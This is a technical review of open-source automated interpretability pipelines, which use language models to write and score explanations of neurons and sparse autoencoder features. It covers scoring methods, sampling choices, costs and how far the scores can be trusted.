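# Open-source pipelines for automated interpretability: what they measure and how far their scores can be trusted

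## What the pipelines do and who uses them

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe in words what a small part of another language model responds to. The description is then tested by giving a model only the description and having it predict when the part will respond. The accuracy of those predictions becomes the score. OpenAI published the first large run of this kind in 2023. Other groups have since released their own code, and there are now tens of millions of descriptions, far too many to check by hand.

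### Neurons, sparse autoencoders and features

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it produces at a given token. A natural way to find out what a neuron does is to gather the passages where its activation is high and look for what they have in common.

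*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier findings that most neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that a single neuron responds to quite different kinds of text. The usual explanation is that a model holds more concepts than it has neurons, so it encodes each concept in a combination of neurons. For example, text about contracts might activate neurons 1 and 2, while text about baseball activates neurons 2 and 3. The different pairs distinguish the topics, but someone who looks only at neuron 2 finds no common theme.

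A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this mixing. It is a small network that researchers train on the internal activations of an existing model, the subject model. Its encoder turns the list of activations at one token, *h*, into a much longer list of numbers *f*₁, *f*₂, … *f*ₘ, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original list from the few that are not:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

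Here *b* is a constant offset and each *d* is a learned direction, a fixed combination of the original activations. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together so that the rebuilt list is as close to *h* as possible. Each learned direction is a feature (many papers call it a "latent"), and the *f* in front of it is that feature's activation at the token. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues explained, fewer than 60 features are active at once, and one of those SAEs has 131,000 features. Ideally, one feature would activate on the contracts pair and another on the baseball pair.

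There are too many of these cleaner units to label by hand. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, counted 1.5 million features in one collection of SAEs for GPT-2, a small, old model. At five minutes a feature, labelling them all would take one person about sixty years of full-time work. For a human baseline to compare with the group's automated explanations, one researcher labelled 35 features, while the models labelled 350. The group estimated that running its pipeline over the whole collection would cost $1,300 with an open model at July 2024 prices, compared with around $200,000 for earlier automated methods.

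### One feature through the loop

Paulo and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with a real feature. First, the subject model processes a large amount of ordinary text (ten million tokens in their experiments), and the software records where each feature is active and how strongly. This feature is active on fragments such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Its activation is zero on fragments about kindergarten or frozen pizzas.

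Next, a language model, the explainer, receives a sample of the activating passages, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short explanation. In the main experiments, the explainer was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and it received 40 passages of 32 tokens each. For this feature, it wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and added that they often indicate "a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context".

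The last step is the test. A language model in the role of scorer receives the explanation and some new passages, and has to mark the ones on which the feature is active. In the illustration there are five:

- "We needed to go back to"
- "The term 'regression' was"
- "game species were driven"
- "baritone Christopher Dylan"
- "except for students entering"

The scorer outputs 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, meaning yes to the first three passages and no to the last two. The software compares these answers with the recorded activations, and the score summarises how often they agree. The diagram uses five passages for simplicity, but Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature when they compared methods.

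This form of the test, in which the scorer judges each passage as a whole, is called detection. In a similar form, called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right places. In the oldest form, a scorer called a simulator predicts an activation value for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

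### The open pipelines

The simulator comes from OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write explanations for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then to simulate the neurons from those explanations. SAEs were not yet widely used on language models, so the explanations were for individual neurons, including polysemantic ones. OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons, along with tools for browsing the data and the code, usually called neuron-explainer. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and it described most of those neurons as "not very interesting".

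Neuronpedia maintains an updated version of OpenAI's code as a Python package, *automated-interpretability*, with a notice that the package is not officially affiliated with OpenAI. EleutherAI keeps a modified copy in its own library for anyone who still wants simulation scores.

That library, now called delphi, began in June 2024 as sae-auto-interp, according to the repository record at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Paulo and colleagues' paper is its most commonly cited account, and with it they released explanations for several sets of SAE features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The package's documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, covers SAEs and transcoders, which are related networks that learn to reproduce a layer's computation rather than copy its activations. One command records activations over ten million tokens, has a compressed Llama 3.1 70B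 explain the first hundred features of a chosen layer, and scores the explanations by detection. Anyone who wants to reproduce the published figures will find the paper's scripts on a separate legacy branch, and EleutherAI warns that the current version may need to be used differently.

Most people see the pipelines' results on Neuronpedia. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built the site in the summer of 2023 as a public reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using OpenAI's data and code. For a while it was a game in which players wrote explanations, a language model scored them, and a leaderboard ranked the players. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The game closed in early 2024, and the site shifted to serving researchers. Lin published the code in March 2025, along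 with over four terabytes of data that included more than 50 million explanations across 11 models.

As of October 2026, Neuronpedia hosts features from much newer models, including Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its server for explaining and scoring features runs delphi, according to the copy of the server's README at Ecosyste.ms, so the two projects are not fully independent. Neuronpedia also offers several ways of writing an explanation. One uses OpenAI's original prompt with newer models. Another, *np_max-act-logits*, is an attempt to replicate a method Anthropic used in its work on attribution graphs.

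SAEBench, by contrast, grades whole SAEs. Neuronpedia credits it to Adam Karvonen and Can Rager. *SAEBench* (2025) combines eight evaluations and applies them to more than 200 SAEs. One is an automated interpretability score of the kind just described, and the others measure properties such as how faithfully an SAE rebuilds the original activations. According to the installation notes in SAEBench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the interpretability test needs an OpenAI key, so this part of the open benchmark depends on a commercial model.

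Transluce, an interpretability startup, has released two small models that it trained for one task each. Its llama_8b_explainer writes descriptions of neurons, and its llama_8b_simulator predicts activations from a description. The other pipelines prompt a large general-purpose model to do these tasks.

### What people do with the scores

The first use of these pipelines is to label features. Visitors to Neuronpedia can search more than 50 million features by the meaning of their explanations, so a mislabeled feature appears in the wrong search results. Labels matter just as much in circuit analysis, which traces how features in one layer influence features in the next on the way to an output. Without labels, the nodes in a circuit diagram are identified only by number. EleutherAI explained and scored every feature in one published circuit, from a model that uses a short biography to guess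 a person's profession. Two Anthropic research fellows wrote the company's open-source circuit-tracing tools, which display their graphs through Neuronpedia.

People use the scores to discard bad labels. Paulo and colleagues accept that their explainer will handle some features badly, because scoring takes little enough compute that they can use it to catch the failures. Later research also uses score thresholds to select features. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) needed about 300 clearly interpretable features to train another model on, and they kept those that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. Any fault in the two scores would have affected which features went into that training set.

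Researchers average the scores over many features to compare designs. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features score much higher than neurons, and that SAEs with more features score higher than smaller ones. Researchers also use these averages to make choices within the pipeline, such as how many examples to show the explainer, and can use the scores to train better explainers.

Labels are of more doubtful use for steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model writes to try to change the output in a particular way. A label helps to find a candidate feature, but a description that predicts which text activates a feature may be a poor guide to what the feature makes the model write. Most of the scores in use test only how well the description predicts activation.

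### Three things in one number

If the return-and-reversal feature had scored poorly, it would have been impossible to tell why from the score alone. The feature might be active on a range of passages too varied for any short description to cover. Or the feature might be clear and the explanation bad. For example, "the word *return*" would miss both the retreat and the circling back. The feature and explanation could also both be fine, and the scorer might have failed to connect "regression" with going back.

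OpenAI pointed out that some neurons may represent concepts for which people have no words, and an explainer could do little about that. Explanations of the same feature can also differ. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has two labels on Neuronpedia. The label from Gemini 2.0 Flash is "Finding maximums". The one from OpenAI's o4-mini describes words for locating or quantifying, such as "find" or "highest", in text about identifying a number or value. An exercise that asks the reader to find the smallest number in a list fits the second label but not the first, so a scorer could judge it differently depending on the label, even though the feature is the same.

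The scorer's effect is the easiest to isolate, since one can keep the explanation fixed and swap the scoring model. EleutherAI did this and found that the scorer's size changed both detection and fuzzing scores. Scores from different scorers still correlated, so ranking features within one run is more reliable than comparing raw scores between two papers. How much the scorer matters also depends on the test. Paulo and colleagues found that Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar distributions of detection and fuzzing scores for the same explanations, whereas Claude's simulation scores were higher on average.

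The harm from this mixing depends on how the score is used. Someone filtering labels can mostly ignore it, since a label that predicts badly is worth dropping whatever the reason, though a weak scorer will discard some good ones. It is a problem for comparing SAEs, because the comparison is supposed to be about the features alone. Paulo and Belrose, who both worked on delphi, now make this objection to the whole approach. Their alternative leaves out the explanation and asks an evaluator to find the odd passage out among five, four of which activate the feature. The resulting score still depends on the evaluator's ability, and it no longer measures whether a label is good.

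### Reliability and validity

Even when readers know what goes into a score, they still have to judge how far to trust it. Psychologists who design tests distinguish between reliability, which is whether a score stays the same when arbitrary choices in the measurement change, and validity, which is whether the score measures what people take it to measure.

These pipelines involve many arbitrary choices. For the fuzzing scores in Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, the software samples ten passages from each of ten bands of activation strength, plus 100 non-activating passages, and runs the scorer at a temperature of 0.7, which makes its answers partly random. A second run could use different passages and get different answers, even though the feature and its label were the same. A score is reliable if it changes little between such runs.

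A score can pass that test and still mislead. For example, the explanation "verbs of movement" is too broad for the return-and-reversal feature, but it rules out passages about baritones and frozen pizzas as well as the right explanation does. If the non-activating passages are random samples of the web, almost none of them will show that it is too broad, and the score will be high again when the test is repeated with fresh passages. EleutherAI acknowledged the problem when it released its library, calling randomly sampled counterexamples "a weak signal for precision".

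Noise limits how valid scores can be. If half the variation in a set of scores is noise, their correlation with anything else, including human judgement, can be expected to be at most √0.5, or about 0.71.

Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, applies both kinds of check to the metrics in SAEBench, which he calls the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. He tests reliability by scoring the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, and validity by comparing the scores of synthetic SAEs with known right answers. Two of the metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, did so badly that he advises against using them at all. Neither involves written explanations, but the result shows that comparisons between SAEs can depend heavily on unchecked metrics. According to Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page, the Matryoshka SAE design came out best on five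 of the eight metrics, including these two.

An explanation of a feature in a real model cannot be checked against a known right answer. Paulo and Belrose instead treat human evaluation as the gold standard, and hold that a language model's judgments are valid only to the extent that they correlate strongly with people's.

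## From activations to a written explanation

The pipeline starts by collecting passages in which a feature is active, because the explainer model needs them to describe the feature. Some features are active too rarely for this to work. For the others, the choice of passages can change the explanation completely, while a larger explainer or a better prompt often changes its score very little.

### Collecting the activations

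Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public text collection, through the subject model in sequences of 256 tokens and counted how often each SAE feature activated. In a 131,000-feature SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never activated. Including those, 30% activated at most 200 times, or once every 50,000 tokens.

Two hundred activations can be too few. The pipeline uses 40 passages to write an explanation and 100 to score it, but active tokens often come in runs, so 200 of them may come from far fewer than 200 passages.

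Most of the silent features are not dead, however. The shares changed a good deal when Paulo and colleagues changed the text or the length of the sequences:

| SAE size | Text | Sequence length (tokens) | Active 200 times or fewer | Never active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | – | 5% |
| 131,000 features | The Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |
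| 16,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | about 10% | – |

The SAEs were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Some features may depend on text more than 256 tokens back, and these cannot activate in shorter sequences. Nearly every feature activated at least once on the Pile, another public collection, which is closer to the Gemma SAEs' training text. The smaller SAE had fewer rare features than the larger one on the same text. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger SAE learned more features specific to its training data.

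A feature that never activates cannot get a score, so it is left out of the average. This complicates comparisons between SAEs. The 131,000-feature SAE scored higher than the 16,000-feature one, but it also had about three times the share of rare features. If rare features are harder to explain, part of its lead could come from leaving some of them out.

### What the explainer reads

Each of the 40 passages is 32 tokens long, and the active tokens can be anywhere in it. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens, and a list after the passage gives their strengths. The prompt also contains worked examples. In one, the marked phrases are idioms such as "over the moon", whose three words have strengths of 5, 6 and 9, and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

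Under its instructions, the explainer writes a short description of what the examples have in common. It may ignore uninformative examples but may not list several possible interpretations. These rules suit a feature with one clear meaning. If a feature responds to two unrelated things, they can lead the explainer to write a vague phrase that covers both or to leave one out.

Paulo and colleagues also expect their pipeline to miss features that depend on something much earlier in the text, because the passages are short. If they used longer passages, they would have to show fewer of them or pay for a much more powerful explainer.

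"Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models" puts the cost of writing explanations at $200 per million features, which looks low. The explainer model reads forty passages of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens, for each feature. The paper's scoring costs imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens for Llama 70B, so reading the passages alone would cost about $435 per million features. EleutherAI's earlier estimate for GPT-2 works out to about $870 per million features with Llama, or $5,700 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even $870 is well below the cost of detection scoring, which is almost $5,900 per million features.

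### Strong activations or the whole range

The simplest way to choose the 40 passages is to take those with the strongest activations. Another is to draw them at random from all the activating passages. A third is to sort those passages by activation strength, split the list into ten equal groups (deciles), and draw the same number from each.

In one example from Paulo and colleagues, the explainer saw only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, and it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, it also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The feature was active on those words too, so the wider explanation scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow one.

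The opposite happened with another feature. When given the passages that activated the feature most strongly, the explainer described food, often leftovers, and people eating, serving or storing it. This description scored 0.89 on both tests. When given passages from the whole range of activations, the explainer described tokens near "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". That could apply to almost any English sentence, and it scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, close to chance.

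Across more than 500 features, sampling by decile did slightly better than taking the strongest passages, with median scores of 0.77 against 0.73 on fuzzing and 0.74 against 0.72 on detection. Random sampling from the whole range did almost as well as sampling by decile. Explanations written from the strongest passages were better at ruling out non-activating text but missed more of the passages where the feature was only weakly active.

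The test favours sampling by decile, because its activating passages also come from the ten deciles in equal numbers. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest passages would not reveal the weakness of top-only explanations. They also scored the explanations on the original test passages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. This method ranks passages by how close their embeddings are to that of the explanation. It changed the order, and top-only explanations did best, with a median of 0.70 against 0.68 for deciles and 0.66 for random sampling.

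No single way of sampling is best for every use. A narrow label may be enough for someone who wants to know what a feature's strongest activations mean, but it is a poor basis for claims about everything the feature does. A user who sees only the label cannot tell how much of the feature's range it covers.

### The same neuron in different texts

Sampling by decile does not help if the whole text collection is unrepresentative. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how misleading a single collection can be. They studied BERT, an older language model that represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. They picked neurons at random and read the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly.

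One of them, neuron 221, seemed easy to interpret because its top sentences in each dataset had an obvious theme, but the themes were unrelated. In questions from Quora, the sentences all asked about the meaning of a song. In passages from Wikipedia, they were historical statements that began with a date, such as the day a British pilot rammed a German bomber in 1940. In novels, they were about people pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something.

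Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four text collections. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of the 768 numbers. So a clear theme in a neuron's top sentences was not evidence that the neuron meant anything in particular.

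This happens because BERT places sentences from the same collection close together, so a simple classifier could tell the four collections apart using only the lists of numbers. Within each collection, sentences about similar things are also close together. The ten sentences in one collection that lie furthest in any given direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a theme, but the furthest ten in another collection come from a different area.

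An automated pipeline could easily make this mistake. An explainer given only Quora questions would write "questions about the meaning of songs", and a scorer that tested the explanation on more Quora questions could well confirm it. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets.

Their result can't be assumed to hold for SAE features. They studied one number per sentence in a small model, while SAE features have an activation at every token and come from a method designed to separate meanings. In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, the median detection score was 0.76 with the Pile and 0.74 with RedPajama-v2, so the features were about as easy to explain with one as with the other. But the explanations themselves could still differ. Testing this would require scoring the explanations written from one collection on passages from the other.

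### Prompts, examples and model size

Most changes to the explainer made little difference compared with the choice of text. Paulo and colleagues varied one thing at a time on the 131,000-feature Gemma SAE, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. The table gives median scores. For comparison, an explanation of a different feature scores 0.51 on both tests.

| Explainer setting | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
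| Llama 70B, 40 examples, strengths shown | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 20 examples | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| No activation strengths | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Llama 8B as explainer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Human explanations | 0.75 | 0.74 |

More examples helped, but only up to 40. Chain of thought, in which the explainer works through the marked words and their surroundings before it answers, took much longer without a clear gain, and Paulo and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. Slightly longer or shorter passages also made little difference.

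Scores dropped most when the small Llama model wrote the explanations, but models bigger than Llama 70B did little better than it. Bills and colleagues had also found that more capable explainers scored higher, although in 2023 even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people. Models' explanations no longer scored worse than people's on fuzzing and detection.

Whether the explainer model has caught up with people depends on which score is used, and by simulation it had not. Human explanations had a median simulation score of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for Claude's and 0.29 for Llama 70B's. The human explanations covered only 100 features, and Paulo and colleagues had tuned their prompts for Llama, so Claude might have done better with prompts tuned for it. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones might not level off at the same point.

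Prompt format also mattered less as explainers improved. OpenAI's original prompt put each token on its own line, followed by its activation. This took about four times as many tokens as the text alone and made the text hard to read. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) tested four simpler formats on GPT-2 XL neurons. The most successful one gave the explainer the plain passage followed by a list of the strongly active tokens, which reduced the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959.

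With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this format raised the average simulation score from 0.17 to 0.21. Five of the authors also rated explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them, and the average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4 as the explainer, both prompts scored 0.17 and were rated about 4.4, and none of the overall differences was statistically significant. Delphi's format, which marks tokens and lists their strengths, resembles another of the four formats, which also beat OpenAI's prompt with GPT-3.5, but by less.

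On neurons that OpenAI's pipeline had already explained fairly well, GPT-3.5 with the best prompt reached a simulation score of 0.29, while GPT-4 scored no more than 0.23 with any prompt. Yet Lee and colleagues rated GPT-4's explanations slightly higher. The ratings and scores may not really conflict, because the two explainers worked on different samples of neurons and nobody rated their explanations side by side. For the same reasons, these scores cannot establish which explainer was better.

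### Training an explainer

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce had a model write many descriptions of each neuron and kept the one that scored best, rather than looking for a better prompt. They then trained a new explainer on the selected descriptions.

"Scaling Automatic Neuron Description" describes the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its pipeline runs a million chat conversations and ten billion tokens of web text through the model and keeps the passages that activate each neuron most strongly. Because activations can be positive or negative, the pipeline keeps a separate set of passages for each sign and writes a description for each set. One neuron, for instance, is strongly positive on text about the East Coast of the United States and strongly negative on text about the Pacific Northwest.

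GPT-4o-mini wrote each description from 10 to 20 passages with the active tokens marked. Choi and colleagues varied the number of passages and the worked example in the prompt to get a variety of descriptions. Scores for the same neuron could differ widely, so a single attempt could easily miss the pattern. For one neuron, the descriptions included technical terms (which scored 0.04), specific capital letters (0.28), mentions of stability or reliability (0.08), and word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" (0.86).

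Choi and colleagues scored candidate descriptions with a simulator, a small Llama model they had trained for the job, because using a large prompted model would have been too slow and expensive. They generated 50 descriptions for each set of passages from 2,000 neurons, picked the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce them directly. The original GPT-4o-mini would have needed 150 attempts to match what the tuned version achieved in 50. For the final database, they took the best of 25 descriptions from the tuned model. They then trained an explainer with eight billion parameters to do the same task, and it scored slightly higher.

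The whole database cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or $46,000 per million. That is far more than delphi's explanations cost, but it includes 25 attempts at each description and the scoring needed to choose between them.

For comparison with the automated descriptions, one of the authors wrote descriptions for 100 neurons. The author could check each attempt with the simulator and revise it, and wrote about three per neuron. On fresh passages, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

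But the simulator had also been used to choose the automated descriptions and had been trained on similar ones. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained as a simulator. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the automated descriptions scored higher for 65 neurons. They kept a smaller lead, so the trained simulator did not account for all of the gain. The winning descriptions might also have scored well by chance on the passages used to choose them, but scores on those passages and on fresh ones differed by only 0.04 on average.

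Neither check shows that people would find the automated descriptions clearer or more accurate. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a trained simulator can pick up on patterns that make no sense to a human reader and give descriptions higher scores because of them. The scores also came mostly from top-activating passages, so they provide little evidence about weaker activations.

The evidence for the training method is weaker. Choi and colleagues measured the benefits of more attempts and of training on the best ones using only the simulator that had chosen them. They also relied on that simulator alone when they found that chain of thought and extra worked examples made descriptions worse. They checked one prompt result with the untrained simulator, and marking the active tokens still beat OpenAI's token-by-token format.

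### Explaining a feature without examples

All these explainers work from passages, so they cannot describe a feature that never activated in the collected text. Some newer methods start instead from the feature's direction, which is available no matter how rarely the feature activates.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that language models can learn to describe the inputs that activate their own features. The subject model explained itself better than other models did, even those that were larger or better at following instructions, possibly because it can use a feature's direction as is, while another model has to learn to translate it. Transluce released a simulator with this work, so checking the explanations still requires text that activates the feature.

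*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's direction into a language model's internal representations and trains the later layers to write the explanation. The trained model can explain features that were not in its training data, including those from separately trained SAEs. It needs a small extra component, called an adapter, to explain features from a different language model. This need fits the idea that translation is part of the difficulty.

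Such a model still has to learn from training examples what a good explanation looks like. If those examples come from an ordinary pipeline, the model can learn to imitate that pipeline's explanations, including its vague labels, and then write similar ones for features for which nobody has collected any text.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, do without a written explanation. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. For each feature, the SAE's encoder has a direction that determines when the feature is active. Liu and Deng multiply this direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the most likely to activate the feature.

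This method needs no text and no explainer, but it works only for features tied to particular tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, it found many such features in the earliest layers and almost none after the first third of the model. It cannot explain a feature such as the one for return and reversal, which is active on many different phrases. Liu and Deng use a similar calculation for the tokens that a feature makes more likely in the output.

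### Revising against counterexamples

An explainer given only activating passages has little evidence against a label as broad as "verbs of movement". It needs counterexamples to produce a more precise one.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to its explanation, ran them through the subject model, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation in light of the activations. They reported that this raised the simulation score, but that score can be too high for broad explanations if the test includes few close counterexamples.

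In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test explanations on "close negatives", sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. For the return-and-reversal feature, a sentence about someone walking to the shops would be a better test than one about frozen pizzas. They also split each explanation into components, so that it can describe a feature with more than one meaning, and refine it step by step in a branching search.

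Ma and colleagues report that the component format and the branching search both improved explanation quality, and that close negatives exposed biases in existing methods. Testing with close negatives matters at least as much as the new explainer, because the extra precision would barely raise scores on a test with only random negatives. But some improvement is to be expected if the same kind of close negative is used both to revise the explanations and to score them. A test not used in the revision, such as human ratings or counterexamples found in another way, would provide stronger evidence.

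A follow-up uses counterexamples to challenge claims about what features represent. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing text that contains reasoning with text that does not. But reasoning text also contains telltale words, and a feature that responds only to those words would pass the test. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) insert these words into other text to see whether they are enough to activate the feature, and use a language model to guide the search for counterexamples. An explainer that worked only from the original passages could not separate the reasoning from the words that usually come with it.

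### Agents that run experiments

In some systems, the explainer is an agent that proposes an explanation, chooses or writes inputs to test it, looks at the activations, and decides what to try next. An early example is MAIA, which worked with image models. Its developers built artificial neurons that responded to known concepts, so they could compare MAIA's descriptions with the right answers. MAIA's descriptions predicted the behaviour of both artificial and real neurons better than those of simpler methods, and often about as well as human labels.

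In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues brought this approach to SAE features in language models. Their agent writes several explanations for a feature, designs an experiment to test each one, and revises the explanations based on the activations it observes. For the return-and-reversal feature, an agent could write one sentence about walking forwards and another about walking back. If only the second activated the feature, the agent could reject the explanation "verbs of movement" without having to find a suitable sentence in the collected text.

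*NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating agents to explain neurons that have more than one meaning. It criticises earlier methods for forcing all of a neuron's meanings into one description, and for writing explanations in a single attempt or picking the best of several without learning from the failures. One of its agents keeps revising the description in response to activations, to make it as precise as possible.

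Experiments give these agents information that no fixed set of passages contains, so there is good reason to expect better explanations. The improvement is hard to measure, though, because an agent that revises its explanation until its predictions match the activations will do well on any score that measures the same match. The agent may also write unusually clear test sentences and settle on an explanation that fits them but fails on the messier text where the feature is normally active. A fair test would use ordinary passages the agent has never seen and a scorer that wasn't used in the revisions, as Choi and colleagues did for their trained explainer.

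## Simulation scoring

A simulator predicts how strongly the component responds at each token, working only from the explanation and the passage.

OpenAI's method converts activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. At each token, the simulator assigns a probability to each of these eleven numbers, and the prediction is their probability-weighted average. For example, if the simulator puts 60% on 0, 30% on 5 and 10% on 10, the prediction is 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.5.

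### The pooled correlation

The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations *a* and the predictions *p*:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²]

The sums run over every token in every test passage, and *ā* and *p̄* are the averages over those tokens. The correlation is "pooled" because all the passages are joined into one list before anything is calculated. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, applied this formula to GPT-4's stored predictions for 400 neurons and reproduced OpenAI's published score for each one.

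Suppose two passages of four tokens each have true activations (0, 0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0). The simulator predicts (0, 5, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0), which is correct except for an extra activation one token too early. Over all eight tokens, the average true activation is 1.25 and the average prediction is 1.875. The numerator is 81.25. The two sums in the denominator are 87.5 and 96.875, and the square root of their product is about 92.07. The score is 81.25 / 92.07, or about 0.88.

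The second passage has no correlation of its own because nothing in it varies, so the formula would divide by zero. It still affects the pooled score, which would be 0.87 without it. If the simulator had wrongly predicted a 5 somewhere in the passage, the pooled score would drop to 0.80.

Multiplying every prediction by ten makes both the top and bottom of the fraction ten times larger, so the score stays at 0.88. Multiplying by any other positive constant, or adding a constant to every prediction, also leaves the score unchanged. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the predictions have the right absolute strength. A simulator that predicts 1 where the real activation is 10 is not penalized if all its other predictions are too low by the same factor. OpenAI's code includes a calibration step that fits the predictions to the scale of the real activations, but Chen points out that this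 step cannot change the score as long as the fitted line slopes upwards.

The relative strength of the predictions does matter. If we square the predictions in the example, those for the first passage become (0, 25, 100, 0) and the score rises to 0.97, because the false alarm is now smaller relative to the correct prediction.

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the activations that the predictions account for, after the best rescaling. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%, 0.5 to 25%, and 0.15 to about 2%.

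### All at once or token by token

The method that takes less compute gets all the predictions from a single prompt. The prompt contains the explanation and the passage, with a slot after each token for its activation, filled with a placeholder for "unknown". The model processes this text once and generates no text. At every position, a language model calculates how probable each possible next token is, so the software can look up the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10 at each slot. The model works from left to right, so each prediction depends only on the text up to that token.

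This all-at-once method needs the probabilities for tokens inside the prompt, which Paulo and colleagues note that the providers of the leading closed models do not release. Open models can also be a problem, because the software may return only the most probable tokens at each slot. When Chen requested the top 20 from Llama 3.1 8B, 21 of 100 trial passages had at least one slot where none of the 20 tokens was a number. Chen raised the limit to 100 and still had to drop 88 of 11,590 passages.

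The alternative is to have the simulator answer for one token at a time. This works through an ordinary API, but it resends much of the same text with each request. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of each method for 100,000 features, with 100 test passages per feature.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
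| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |

The $31,500 figure is hypothetical because Claude is a closed model. Anyone simulating with Claude through its API would have to pay the token-by-token price, which is 35 times the price of fuzzing with the same model. The real gap may be smaller, because the estimates leave out caching. About 90% of the token-by-token input is repeated text that a provider could cache and charge less for.

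The table also assumes far more passages than simulation normally uses. OpenAI's test used ten per neuron. Since cost is proportional to the number of passages, all-at-once simulation with Llama on ten passages would cost about $360 per 100,000 features, less than detection on 100 passages. Simulation becomes expensive when it is used to test an explanation on a wide range of text.

### Top-and-random passages

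A test on ten randomly chosen passages would be useless for most features. If a feature is active on one token in 50,000, it takes about 780 random passages of 64 tokens to find one active token. In ten passages, the true activations would usually all be zero, so no score could be computed.

OpenAI's solution was a "top-and-random" set, which combined five passages that activate the neuron most strongly with five random ones. Paulo and colleagues describe the extra top passages as a source of bias that researchers accept because including them reduces noise with little compute.

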